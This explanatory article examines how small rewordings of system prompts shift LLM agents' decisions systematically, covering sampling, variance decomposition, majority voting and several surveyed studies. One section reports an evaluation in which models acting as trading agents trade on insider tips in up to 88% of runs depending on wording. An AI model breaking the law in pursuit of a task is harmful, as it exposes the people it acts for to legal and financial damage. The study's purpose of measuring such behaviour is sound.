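# How small changes in system-prompt wording cause systematic errors in LLM agents

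## What is a system prompt, and what counts as a small change to it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Companies build products on these models by placing a fixed set of instructions, called the system prompt, before anything a user writes. The system prompt typically names the product, describes the tools the model may use and sets rules for using them. The product is an agent when the model uses those tools over several steps to pursue a goal.

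Developers revise system prompts often, and many of the revisions are small, such as a softer word, a new heading, or a rule added after a complaint. A small edit can still shift an agent's decisions in the same direction across runs. An agent that handles cases under one prompt may then repeat the same mistake thousands of times a day.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund claims. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* lists customer support, including issuing refunds, as one of two especially promising uses of agents. The shop's agent has three tools, which let it look up an order, pay a refund, or escalate the case to a human employee. One line of its system prompt reads "Escalate unclear cases."

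### How a model turns a prompt into text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the Claude models of 2025, a token averaged about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next one.

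Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the refund agent's next token can only be "refund" or "escalate", and their scores are 2 and 1. At temperature 1, the formula gives "refund" a probability of 73% and "escalate" 27%. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities are 88% and 12%, and at temperature 2 they are 62% and 38%. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "refund" approaches 100%. By convention, software given a temperature of 0 always picks the token with the highest score.

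An edit to the prompt changes the scores themselves. If a reworded line raises the score of "escalate" from 1 to 1.5, its probability at temperature 1 rises from 27% to 38% for every claim with those scores, in every run. At temperature 0, the same edit would change nothing, because 1.5 is still below 2, but an edit that raised the score to 2.1 would make the agent escalate all of those claims. Real agents usually write many tokens before they act, so the probability of escalating depends on a long chain of draws. The wording still affects the outcome through the scores, and the randomness still comes from drawing each token.

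A model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can change the model's choice between two tokens with nearly equal scores. After the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that the number of requests no longer affected the result, all 1,000 answers were identical.

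Developers cannot lower the temperature of many current commercial models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an error for any value but the default, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting whenever the model's reasoning mode is on. Two runs of the same prompt on the same task can therefore differ, and anyone measuring the effect of an edit has to distinguish it from this variation between runs.

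### The agent loop

An agent repeats the cycle of reading and writing many times. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Applied to the refund agent, they go like this:

1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles the full prompt: the system prompt, the descriptions of the tools and the customer's message.
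2. The model generates either a message to the customer or a request to call a tool, such as a lookup of the customer's order.
3. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the lengthened prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a message instead of a tool request.

A single turn, from the user's message to the agent's reply, can include hundreds of tool calls. After each call, the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The model therefore receives the line "Escalate unclear cases" when it decides whether to look up the order, when it reads the result, and when it decides whether to pay. A slightly biased phrase can affect every step. Later steps also depend on earlier ones, so if the agent skips the lookup, it makes all its later decisions with less information. Anthropic warns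 that errors can compound in this way and recommends extensive testing in isolated environments.

Every item in the prompt has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. In OpenAI's interface, the roles in descending order of weight are system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier messages). A developer's standing instructions may appear under more than one of these roles. With coding agents, some of these instructions are in separate files, such as AGENTS.md, which the harness loads into the prompt. For studying wording, all these standing instructions belong together, because they are in the prompt before the user's first request and stay there.

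### What system prompts contain

Vendors rarely publish their system prompts in full, so researchers rely largely on leaks. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) merged four community collections into a corpus of 407 prompts from 62 vendors. Of these, 376 are leaked or reconstructed, and nobody outside the vendors can confirm that they are complete or accurate. Anthropic publishes the other 31 itself.

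Most of the text is operating instructions. A simple classifier that sorted paragraphs by their words assigned 58% of the words to tools and protocols, 12% to formatting and style, 7% to memory and context, and 5% to safety policy. For coding agents and autonomous agents, the share for tools was above 80%. The classifier is rough (it got 35 of 48 sampled passages right), but a separate count of emphatic lines supports its result. Among 4,725 lines with markers such as NEVER or CRITICAL, 639 concern the use of tools and 56 concern harmful content. So an edit to an agent's prompt will most often change a rule about when to use which tool, like the shop's.

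System prompts vary widely in length. In the corpus, prompts for autonomous agents average 4,590 words, those for coding agents 3,878, and those for narrow assistants embedded in other products 1,368. Published versions can understate the length. Patsakis and colleagues compared Anthropic's official prompts with leaked ones for five Claude models, and the official texts averaged 3,080 words while the leaked ones averaged 20,215. Much of the difference was material about tools. *Arbiter* (2026), a study of coding agents' prompts taken from public software packages, counts 1,490 lines for Anthropic's Claude Code, 298 for OpenAI's Codex CLI and 245 for Google's Gemini CLI.

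These are prominent products, and the typical deployed agent probably has a much shorter system prompt. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 51.5% of the deployed agents had system prompts of under 500 tokens (a few paragraphs), while 12.1% had prompts of more than 10,000 tokens. Interviews with the developers suggest that the long prompts usually grew piecemeal, as teams added guardrails, exceptions and company policies.

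Some of the text in system prompts is copied from other products' prompts. Patsakis and colleagues compared prompts by their overlapping five-word sequences and found that 54% of the sequences in the prompt of RooCode, a coding agent, also appear in the prompt of Cline, the open-source agent it descends from. For Tencent's CodeBuddy the overlap with Cline was 50%, and the sentence that introduces the assistant differs only in the product's name. Verbatim copying on this scale is confined to a few families of products, and many agents with similar jobs have prompts with almost no text in common. Within those families, a badly worded phrase in one prompt can end up in several products.

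Developers often revise system prompts, and the official Claude prompts give the best-dated record of these revisions. Anthropic added or removed an average of 1,319 words between releases of the Sonnet prompt and 1,424 between releases of the Opus prompt (a replaced word counts as both a removal and an addition). Leaked versions of Claude's prompt show more than ten times as much change, but Patsakis and colleagues give that figure little weight because two leaks may capture different portions of the text.

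Developers who write instruction files for their own coding agents work in smaller steps. *Agent READMEs* (2025) examines 100 commits, or saved revisions, to such files and reports that 92 of them added, corrected or deleted an instruction. The changes were mostly short additions, made days apart, and deletions were minimal. Teammates may never hear of such an edit. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Tafreshipour and colleagues that only 21.9% of commits that change a prompt mention the change.

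### Three kinds of small edit

Patsakis and colleagues studied only the texts of prompts, and they leave open whether differences between prompts change what the deployed products do. To answer that for a given edit, we first need to know whether the edit *should* change anything. The shop's line can change in three ways.

| Kind of edit | New text in place of "Escalate unclear cases." | What the developer now asks for |
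|---|---|---|
| Meaning-preserving rewording | "If a case is unclear, escalate it." | The same as before |
| Directional wording | "Escalate only truly unclear cases." | The same rule, with a hint that fewer cases qualify |
| Added or deleted rule | "Escalate unclear cases. Refund claims under $50 without escalating." | A different task |

Meaning-preserving rewording also includes changes to format and names, such as turning a paragraph into a bulleted list or renaming the escalation tool. Deciding whether an edit preserves meaning takes some judgement. Changing "Escalate unclear cases" to "Escalate ambiguous cases" can alter the instruction, even though the two words look like synonyms. A claim with no receipt is unclear but not ambiguous, so an agent could reasonably treat it differently after the change.

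Directional wording keeps the rule but changes its emphasis, caution, framing or scope. Vendors recommend such phrases for controlling how a model behaves. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask the user a question, and it offers sample text containing the words "bias towards action" to developers who want the model to work more independently. That phrase could well reduce escalations in the refund agent's prompt, although it does not mention them. Its effect depends much on the lines around it. Patsakis and colleagues found that 85 of the 407 prompts in the corpus contained language both for and against asking clarifying questions. The two may apply to different situations, but where both apply, a few words of emphasis could decide which one the agent follows.

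Suppose the shop runs its agent on the same 100 borderline claims before and after an edit, repeating the runs enough times to rule out run-to-run noise, and escalations fall from 40 to 25.

If the edit was "If a case is unclear, escalate it", the fall in escalations is an inconsistency, because the developer made the same request twice and the agent handled 15 claims differently. At least one of the two figures must be wrong, and the developer can know this without knowing how many claims needed a human's attention. Meaning-preserving edits are therefore a useful way to test for errors even when nobody has established the right answers.

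If the edit was the $50 rule, the same fall may only mean that the agent obeyed it. An agent that kept escalating $20 claims after the edit would be at fault. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when developers revise skill files, which tell a coding agent how a project works. Across 16 open models, an added rule raised compliance in a single answer by 0.41 on average, where 1 would be a move from never complying to always complying. The developer has to check which claims account for the fall. If all 15 were for less than $50, the rule worked. If some were for $400, the agent also applied the rule to cases it does not cover, and that part of the shift is an error.

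"Escalate only truly unclear cases" is harder to judge. The developer presumably wanted fewer escalations but never specified how many fewer, so 25 could be about right or far too low. Judging that number requires deciding which claims should reach a human, which the word "truly" doesn't specify.

In practice, developers mix these kinds of change. Wang and colleagues found that 55% of revisions to skill files change a rule or procedure, and a developer who adds a rule may well tidy the sentences around it in the same commit. If escalations then drop, the drop combines the effect of the new rule with any effect of the tidying, and the developer has to test the edits separately to distinguish them.

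## When is an error caused by wording systematic and not random?

An agent's error is systematic if it keeps recurring when the same prompt and task are rerun, and random if the agent would often avoid it on a second run. If the shop edits the escalation line in its prompt and sees more mistakes the next day, the cause may be the edit, a harder batch of claims, or chance in token sampling. An equation separates these causes.

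### The parts of a failure rate

Let p(w,t) be the probability that the agent fails task t under wording w. The shop could estimate it by running one prompt on one claim many times and counting the failures. Across a set of wordings and a set of tasks, each of these probabilities splits into four parts:

$$p(w,t) = m + a(w) + b(t) + c(w,t)$$

The mean, m, is the failure rate averaged over every wording and task in the test. The wording effect, a(w), is wording w's average failure rate minus m, so it is positive if the agent fails more than usual under that wording. Task difficulty, b(t), is task t's average failure rate minus m. A claim with contradictory evidence might have a high b(t). The wording-by-task effect, c(w,t), is the part of the failure rate for wording w on task t that the first three terms don't account for. It is large when a wording hurts or helps on one task by more than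 those terms predict.

These four terms describe probabilities, but a single run either fails or succeeds. If the agent has a 30% chance of failing a claim, one run gives a failure rate of either 0% or 100%, and the difference from 30% is run-to-run noise. Each rerun draws new noise but doesn't change the four terms.

The equation is a simple case of generalizability theory, a method from psychometrics for estimating how much a score depends on the test conditions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using the method with language models, adds the condition that the wordings must be versions of the same request, which rules out edits like the $50 rule.

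### A shift with a direction and a shift without one

Suppose the shop tries two rewordings of its escalation line on five kinds of claim. A failure means paying a claim that a human should have checked, or escalating one that the agent should have paid. The failure rates below are invented, and we assume enough runs to make the noise negligible.

| Kind of claim | Original | Rewording A | Change (points) | Rewording B | Change (points) |
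|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No receipt | 10% | 18% | +8 | 30% | +20 |
| Damaged item | 30% | 39% | +9 | 12% | −18 |
| Late return | 20% | 27% | +7 | 35% | +15 |
| Missing parcel | 40% | 50% | +10 | 24% | −16 |
| Wrong size | 25% | 31% | +6 | 24% | −1 |
| Mean | 25% | 33% | +8 | 25% | 0 |

Subtracting the original rate from the new one removes m and b(t), which are the same under both wordings, and leaves the difference in wording effects plus the difference in wording-by-task effects. For rewording A, the difference in wording effects accounts for 8 points on every kind of claim, and the difference in wording-by-task effects adds only 0, +1, −1, +2 and −2. For rewording B, the wording effects are equal, so the whole change comes from the wording-by-task effects.

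Both shifts would recur if the shop reran the test, so both are systematic, but only rewording A shifts the error rate in one direction across tasks, adding 8 mistakes per 100 claims. Rewording B leaves the total unchanged, so a shop that checked only the total would miss that customers without a receipt face three times as many mistakes as before.

The average of zero also depends on the mix of claims. If 60% of claims after Christmas lacked a receipt and the other four kinds made up 10% each, rewording B would raise the overall failure rate by 10 points. Any wording effect is an average over a particular set of tasks, so it can change when the tasks change.

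The same effect can also count as noise in one setting and as bias in another. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) lists prompt formatting among the possible sources of "prediction noise", the variation between answers to a fixed question, which averaging can reduce. This classification makes sense for a researcher who can draw a new format for each run, but the shop deploys one prompt, so it gets the same a(w) on every claim.

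### Consistent across what?

A "consistent" effect of wording can mean one that repeats across runs, tasks or models, and evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

The least demanding test of whether an error is systematic is whether it repeats across runs, and some apparent effects of wording fail it. *Scientific Agents* (2026) compared system prompts describing a scientific profession with a baseline prompt, on 280 questions in three separate runs. The profession prompts scored 1.8 points higher than the baseline in one run, the same in another and 0.4 points higher in the third. A researcher who had seen only the run with the 1.8-point difference might have reported an improvement.

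Results can also agree across reruns and still depend on the prompt's wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models a fixed set of genes and asked for a ranked top 20, using two prompts with similar meanings. With some models the two lists barely overlapped, and the sensitivity to wording persisted even when each prompt gave highly stable lists across reruns. Wording and wording-by-task effects are the same in every run, so rerunning one prompt cannot reveal them. In the terms of *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, agreement between runs generalizes only to that prompt and that model.

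To show that an effect repeats across tasks, the developer has to look at the change on each task, as in the table. Checking for repetition across runs is not enough, because the effect of rewording B repeats across runs but not across tasks.

Whether a wording effect repeats across models also has to be tested separately. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) took prompts tuned for one model and tested them unchanged on others. Accuracy on chess puzzles rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in 2. Tuned prompts differ from each other by more than a few words, so this is only indirect evidence about small edits. By contrast, *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to go along with what it is told), found that assertive framing shifted answers in the same direction in all seven models it covered. The size of the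 shift ranged from 9 to 47 points, so a result from one model would have given a developer little idea of how large the effect would be in another.

### Why spread shows no direction

Researchers often summarise the effect of wording by its spread, the gap between the highest and lowest rate of a behaviour across a set of wordings. Noise alone can produce a large spread. Suppose ten wordings have the same effect, and the agent has a 30% chance of failing each claim. If the shop runs each wording once on 100 claims, each measured failure rate has a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, and the expected spread is about 14 points. With twenty wordings it would be about 17, because the highest and lowest rates tend to be further apart in a larger set.

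Even with the noise removed, the spread leaves out most of what the shop needs to know. The spread between the original line and rewording A is 8 points, and it would be the same if A had reduced failures instead of increasing them. The spread between the original and rewording B is zero, even though results for individual kinds of claim changed by up to 20 points. A spread measured on one model also can't be used to predict the effect on another. To establish the direction of an error, the developer needs to know how much a specific wording raises or lowers failures on each task.

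### What temperature zero does and doesn't remove

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the noise in single answers, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation.

Setting the temperature to 0 may not make an agent's scores more consistent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) ran three models with two harnesses on 500 software tasks, ten times each, at temperature 0 and at the temperature each model's developer suggests. The standard deviation of the overall score never fell at temperature 0 and sometimes rose, for one agent from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small differences grew into different strategies. The rounding differences that Thinking Machines traced in single answers can start such a divergence.

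Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove bias and can make it worse. If a rewording makes the wrong choice even slightly more likely than the right one, the agent will make that error in nearly every run. Lowering the temperature can also change the average success rate. DeepSWE-preview, one of the models Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 with the same harness.

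### When a majority vote makes things worse

Another common remedy is to run the agent several times and take the most frequent decision. Suppose the shop runs its agent five times on each claim, and the agent makes the wrong choice between paying and escalating with probability p in each run, independently. The vote is wrong if three or more runs are wrong:

$$P(\text{vote wrong}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

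Voting reduces an error rate of 20% to about 6%, but it raises an error rate of 60% to about 68%, which would approach 100% with more runs. The runs have independent noise but share the prompt and the task, and therefore every term of the equation above. Voting therefore reduces errors that vary between runs but can reinforce errors that stay the same across them.

Voting can also magnify the effect of a wording. In the invented table, rewording A raises the failure rate for missing parcels from 40% to 50%. After a vote of five, the original wording's 40% falls to 32% and the 50% stays the same, so the gap grows from 10 points to 18. For claims without a receipt, where the rates were 10% and 18%, the vote shrinks the gap from 8 points to under 4. Whether voting helps depends on whether the agent's failure rate starts above or below 50%, which a developer can't easily tell without the right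 answers.

With more than two possible answers, voting fails when a wrong answer is the most common one, even if it makes up less than half of the samples, as *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proves. More samples then only make the wrong answer look more certain. Models that reason at length before answering may have this problem more often. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), Althoubi turned reasoning on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 answers. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. This hurt voting less than might be expected, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote could change the outcome.

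Wording can change which answer wins a majority vote. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested models that pick the better of two responses, using two templates that asked for an impartial evaluation in different words. Changing the template changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The sample is small, and the second template also added step-by-step instructions, but the result fits a wording-by-task effect, in which voting settles on one answer under each prompt but the answers differ between prompts.

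In general, each kind of repetition removes a different part of the error. If a developer averages results over V wordings, N tasks and R runs of each combination, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NVR}$$

where each σ² is the variance of one term and σ²ₑ is that of the noise. This is a simplified form of the formula that Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses for evaluations of models. More runs shrink only the last term. More tasks shrink everything except the first, the wording effect, which stays at full size as long as V is 1.

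Messing shows the consequence with judges that score conversations between people and chatbots. With one judge and one prompt, the usual 95% confidence interval had reasonable coverage at 100 conversations but contained the true value only 78% of the time at 2,000. The extra conversations narrowed the interval but could not correct the error in the estimate at its center.

### How large the parts are

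Several studies from 2025 and 2026 estimate these variances, and their results seem at first to contradict each other, most sharply on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) attribute over half of the variance in MMLU results to prompt changes that preserve the correct answer, such as typos, extra punctuation and paraphrases. Messing attributes 2.7% to the prompt.

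Most of the conflict probably comes from which variation each study divides up. Romanou and colleagues look at individual answers and count all variation in whether a model gets the *same* question right under different prompts. That includes the wording effect, the wording-by-task effect and, because they ran each combination only once, run-to-run noise, so they call their figure an upper bound. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains that single runs cannot separate noise from the most detailed interaction, and it ran everything three times for this reason. Messing divides up the variance of the *average* score over 200 questions, where wording-by-task effects and noise largely cancel out, so a prompt could flip dozens of answers in both directions and barely change the average.

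So the two figures are compatible. On MMLU, wording may well change many individual answers but barely change the average, which would make it more like rewording B than rewording A. Average accuracy under Messing's four prompts ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Messing left out a fifth prompt, which didn't instruct the model to answer with a letter, because many of the responses to it were cut off. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%, so this share depends heavily on which prompts the researcher treats as equivalent.

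The share of variance that comes from the prompt also depends on the behaviour being measured. Across the eight tests in *Brittlebench*, prompt changes accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by asking for uses of a plastic bottle. It used 10 prompts and ran each combination of model and prompt 100 times, so that noise could be measured separately. For the originality of the ideas, the prompt explained 36% of the variance, the model 41%, the pairing of prompt and model 12%, and reruns 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained only 4% and reruns 34%. The 36% is not an estimate for small edits, because only four of the ten prompts were minor variations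 of the baseline and the rest included larger changes, such as a creative persona or a worked example.

For agents, run-to-run noise is often a larger part of the total variance. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) mostly ran each question 64 times under one fixed prompt. On GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks with tools, differences between questions explained 30% to 77% of the variance, depending on the model and the difficulty level, and differences between runs of the same question explained the rest. The 30% figure was for GPT-4o on the hardest level, where it succeeded 6.6% of the time. GPT-5 succeeded 44.2% of the time on that level, and differences between questions explained 63% of its variance.

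Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents scientific tasks under every combination of five settings, including the model, the time limit and the information in the prompt, and ran each combination five times. Among serious attempts, the settings explained 46% of the variance in scores, and differences between reruns explained the other 54%. In 42% of the combinations, the agent finished in some runs and not in others. Another setting was an instruction to verify the answer, which ranged from a request to a ban on submitting unconvincing work. It had the smallest effect of the five on every task where the researchers compared the settings. The most and least successful versions of the instruction differed by at most 0.13 standard deviations of the run-to-run noise, compared with 1.5 to 1.9 for information about the task.

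Even with this much noise, most failures can still be systematic. In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), Lee analysed 22 models that had each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times. The model failed every time in 65.0% of model-task pairs, succeeded every time in 12.5%, and had mixed results in 22.5%. By those counts, about 85% of failed runs came from pairs that never succeeded. Three attempts are few, since a model with an 80% failure rate would fail all three about half the time, but a test of a recent agent with five attempts per task found a similar pattern. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 42 of 50 computer tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in no runs on six. Those six tasks accounted for 30 of the 32 runs without full credit.

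These tasks were short, and noise may matter more on longer ones. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split the errors of fixed models into bias and variance, and found that the share of variance grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. However, their measure can count a systematic effect of wording as variance. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that when each run gives a single answer and the most common answer is correct, the measure counts practically all of the error as variance. If a rewording raised an agent's error rate on a claim from 20% to 40%, the measure would still classify the errors this way, even though the increase would recur every time the test was rerun.

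A failure that repeats under one prompt may also have a cause other than the prompt's wording. When only one wording is tested, a(w) and c(w,t) cannot be separated from m and b(t), so a task that the agent always fails may be too hard for it. The agent studies above either kept one prompt or changed what the prompt asked for, so none of them isolates the effect of rewording.

Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work in a command line, covers 17 models under six harnesses, each with its own system prompt, tools and agent loop. The effect of a harness varied between models with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published error bars include only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once Messing included the variation between tasks and harnesses, the error bars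 of all 16 pairs overlapped. It is unknown how much of the 3.5 points comes from the system prompts, because the tools and agent loops also differed between harnesses.

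## How much do agents change when a prompt is reworded but means the same?

Rewording a prompt can leave a model's behaviour unchanged or nearly reverse it, and the size of the effect can vary between tasks even for the same model. Researchers first measured this on tasks with one short answer. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts, such as separators or capital letters, on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median spread in accuracy over ten random layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest spread, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, found that adding a single space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers. Accuracy fell only from 78.6%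 to 78.5% and 78.4%, because almost as many answers became correct as became wrong. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, and researchers now study decisions, such as whether a trading agent breaks the law. They also usually run each prompt many times, which helps to separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs.

In early studies, whether a prompt change raised or lowered accuracy seemed to depend on the model. When Salinas and Morstatter turned a question into a command ("Select the best label" in place of "Which label is best?"), accuracy rose from 41.8% to 49.4% in the smallest version of Llama 2 and fell from 57.7% to 54.4% in the next size up. With 11,000 answers per prompt, neither change is likely to be noise. Sclar and colleagues likewise found only a weak correlation between the prompt layouts that worked well for one model and those that worked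 well for another.

### A trading agent that breaks the law under some wordings

*Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (2025), by Henselmans and Prinzhorn of the Aithos Foundation, reports some of the largest effects of wording on agents' decisions. It uses a scenario from a deception study by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn. The model plays a trading agent at a firm that may go bankrupt. A colleague tips it off about an unannounced merger and adds that management would be unhappy if anyone found out that the firm had acted on inside information. The agent commits a violation if it trades on the tip.

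Henselmans and Prinzhorn wrote 36 variants of this scenario, in nine sets of four. Some sets changed only the name of the agent, manager, firm or stock; others changed punctuation, formatting or sentence structure; and others rewrote the whole text. Each of seven models ran every variant 300 times at a temperature of 0.7, or 10,800 runs per model.

GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to trade on the tip under every variant. DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B all committed violations, and three of these four went from 0% under one variant to between 70% and 88% under another. Llama had the largest spread, at 88.7 points. Changing only the firm's name had a large effect on Llama, which traded illegally in 43.0% of runs at "Meridian Partners", 53.0% at "Granite Capital", 77.3% at "WhiteStone Inc" (the original name) and 88.3% at "Phoenix Asset Management".

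Noise can't explain differences of this size. With 300 runs, a measured rate has a standard error of at most 2.9 points, so if all 36 variants had identical effects, the highest and lowest rates would differ by about 12 points or less on average. The researchers also ran the original text in six batches of 300, and those rates were much closer together than the rates for different variants. The effects are therefore systematic in the sense that they repeat across runs, and a firm that deployed one of these wordings would keep getting roughly the same rate.

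It is less certain that all 36 variants mean the same thing. In one full rewrite, the market is down 0.3% instead of 0.2%, and the firm's holding has lost 8% instead of 7%. These changes hardly matter to the decision, but the rewrite also replaces "The stock will skyrocket!" with "Stock should jump significantly". This is a weaker promise of profit, which could reasonably affect an agent weighing the gain against the risk, so it counts as directional wording by the definitions used here. The 88.7-point spread covers all the variants, so some of it may come from edits like this one. The results for the firm's name don't have this problem, since insider trading is just as illegal at Phoenix as at Meridian, and they still differ by 45 points.

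The variants also changed text throughout the scenario, including the colleague's message and the agent's tool outputs. In the refund shop, this would be like rewording the customers' emails and the order records along with the system prompt. A developer who edits one line of a system prompt changes far less text. Henselmans and Prinzhorn found that rewording had larger effects on average than changing names or punctuation, and they point out that rewording also changes the most tokens.

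With only one scenario, the study can't show whether an effect repeats across tasks. Llama might be more willing to break rules whenever the firm is called Phoenix, or only in this story. All four models that committed violations did so more often under the original text than under the variants on average. Four models would all fall on the same side by chance about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that the effect is consistent across models. The result surprised the researchers, who had expected safety training to make models more careful with a well-known test.

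They offer two explanations. The original may contain cues that push models towards the trade and that the variants happened to remove. Alternatively, the models may have seen the published paper in training and learned to imitate the misbehaviour it describes, even though the paper is marked for exclusion from training data. In that case, the original would not be comparable to the variants, because the models would already have learned how its story goes. The Aithos Foundation's *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, a follow-up on the same scenario, recommends testing with families of equivalent prompts and with private test sets. Private test sets would mainly help if publication is part of the problem, so that part of the advice fits the second explanation better.

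The three models that never broke the law had a spread of zero, but they may still be sensitive to wording. Under the softmax formula, a half-point rise in a token's score changes its probability much only when a rival's score is close. If its only rival is 10 points ahead, the rise takes the token's probability from 0.0045% to 0.0075%, which 300 runs would almost never reveal. A model that firmly refuses insider trading could still respond differently to a reworded prompt when the decision is closer, and Henselmans and Prinzhorn warn against treating the refusals as evidence of general robustness.

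### Swapping the system prompt in the dictator game

To isolate the effect of a system prompt, researchers have to change it and hold everything else fixed. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benevolent Dictators?* using the dictator game, an economics experiment in which one player alone decides how to split a sum of money with another. People give away about 28% on average. The researchers had eight models split $10 under eight system prompts. One prompt was empty, three were very short (such as "You are a helpful assistant."), and four were long prompts from the commercial products DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. They also wrote ten neutral phrasings of the request by hand and ran each ten times, which gave up to 100 decisions for each model with each system prompt.

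Most decisions were even splits. Switching among the short prompts changed little in any model except Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt made several models markedly more generous, Grok's did the same for Gemini, GPT and Llama, and Claude's had no significant effect. The game stayed the same, so text that never mentioned the decision still shifted it. However, a long product prompt adds many instructions about tone and conduct, so it is not a rewording of "You are a helpful assistant," and a model that becomes more generous may be following those instructions. The small effect of the short prompts is the relevant result for meaning-preserving rewording, but those prompts contain too few words to leave much room for an effect.

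The clearest effect of rewording in this study came from changing the unit of money. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the sum was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin", which BTC abbreviates. The researchers tested eight units on eight models, so this contrast is one of many they could have picked out. Each model also converted its own free-form answers into numbers, and a conversion mistake could look like generosity.

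The larger shifts probably repeat across runs, because each setting had up to 100 decisions. DeepSeek's prompt also shifted several models in the same direction, though the paper lists Llama both among the models that shifted and among those that barely moved. Every result comes from the same game, so the study doesn't show whether the effects are consistent across tasks. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and they had no tools and made only one decision per run.

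### Rewording the instructions of agents that work with files

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) tests rewording more directly. Its agents worked for up to 50 turns in a folder of documents, where they could list, read and write files and run code. The researchers built four folders, on a city's participatory budget, a hospital's staffing plan, a college's course catalogue and the monitoring of local waterways. In the open-ended conditions, the whole system prompt was a single sentence such as "Do what you want." or "You have no assigned task." The researchers counted a run as productive if the agent wrote something or set itself a task, even if the result was an empty file.

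They then wrote two rewordings of each of these two sentences and tried them on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with ten runs for each combination of rewording and folder. Llama's share of productive runs varied a great deal:

| System prompt | City budget | Hospital | College | Waterways | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do whatever you would like to do." | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% | 95% |
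| "It is entirely up to you what you do." | 80% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 87.5% |
| "No task has been assigned to you." | 50% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 42.5% |
| "There is currently no task for you to complete." | 90% | 70% | 70% | 90% | 80% |

The last two rows are the most informative because both sentences reword "You have no assigned task.", yet the second produced more output in all four folders, by 40, 20, 30 and 60 points. Ten runs are too few to trust any single cell, but across the four folders, 17 of 40 runs were productive with the first sentence and 32 of 40 with the second. Chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in a thousand. This looks like a wording effect in the strict sense, because the shift has the same direction from task to task. It is also hard to explain by a difference in meaning. If either sentence discourages work, it should be the second, which says that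 there is no task to complete, but Llama produced more with that one.

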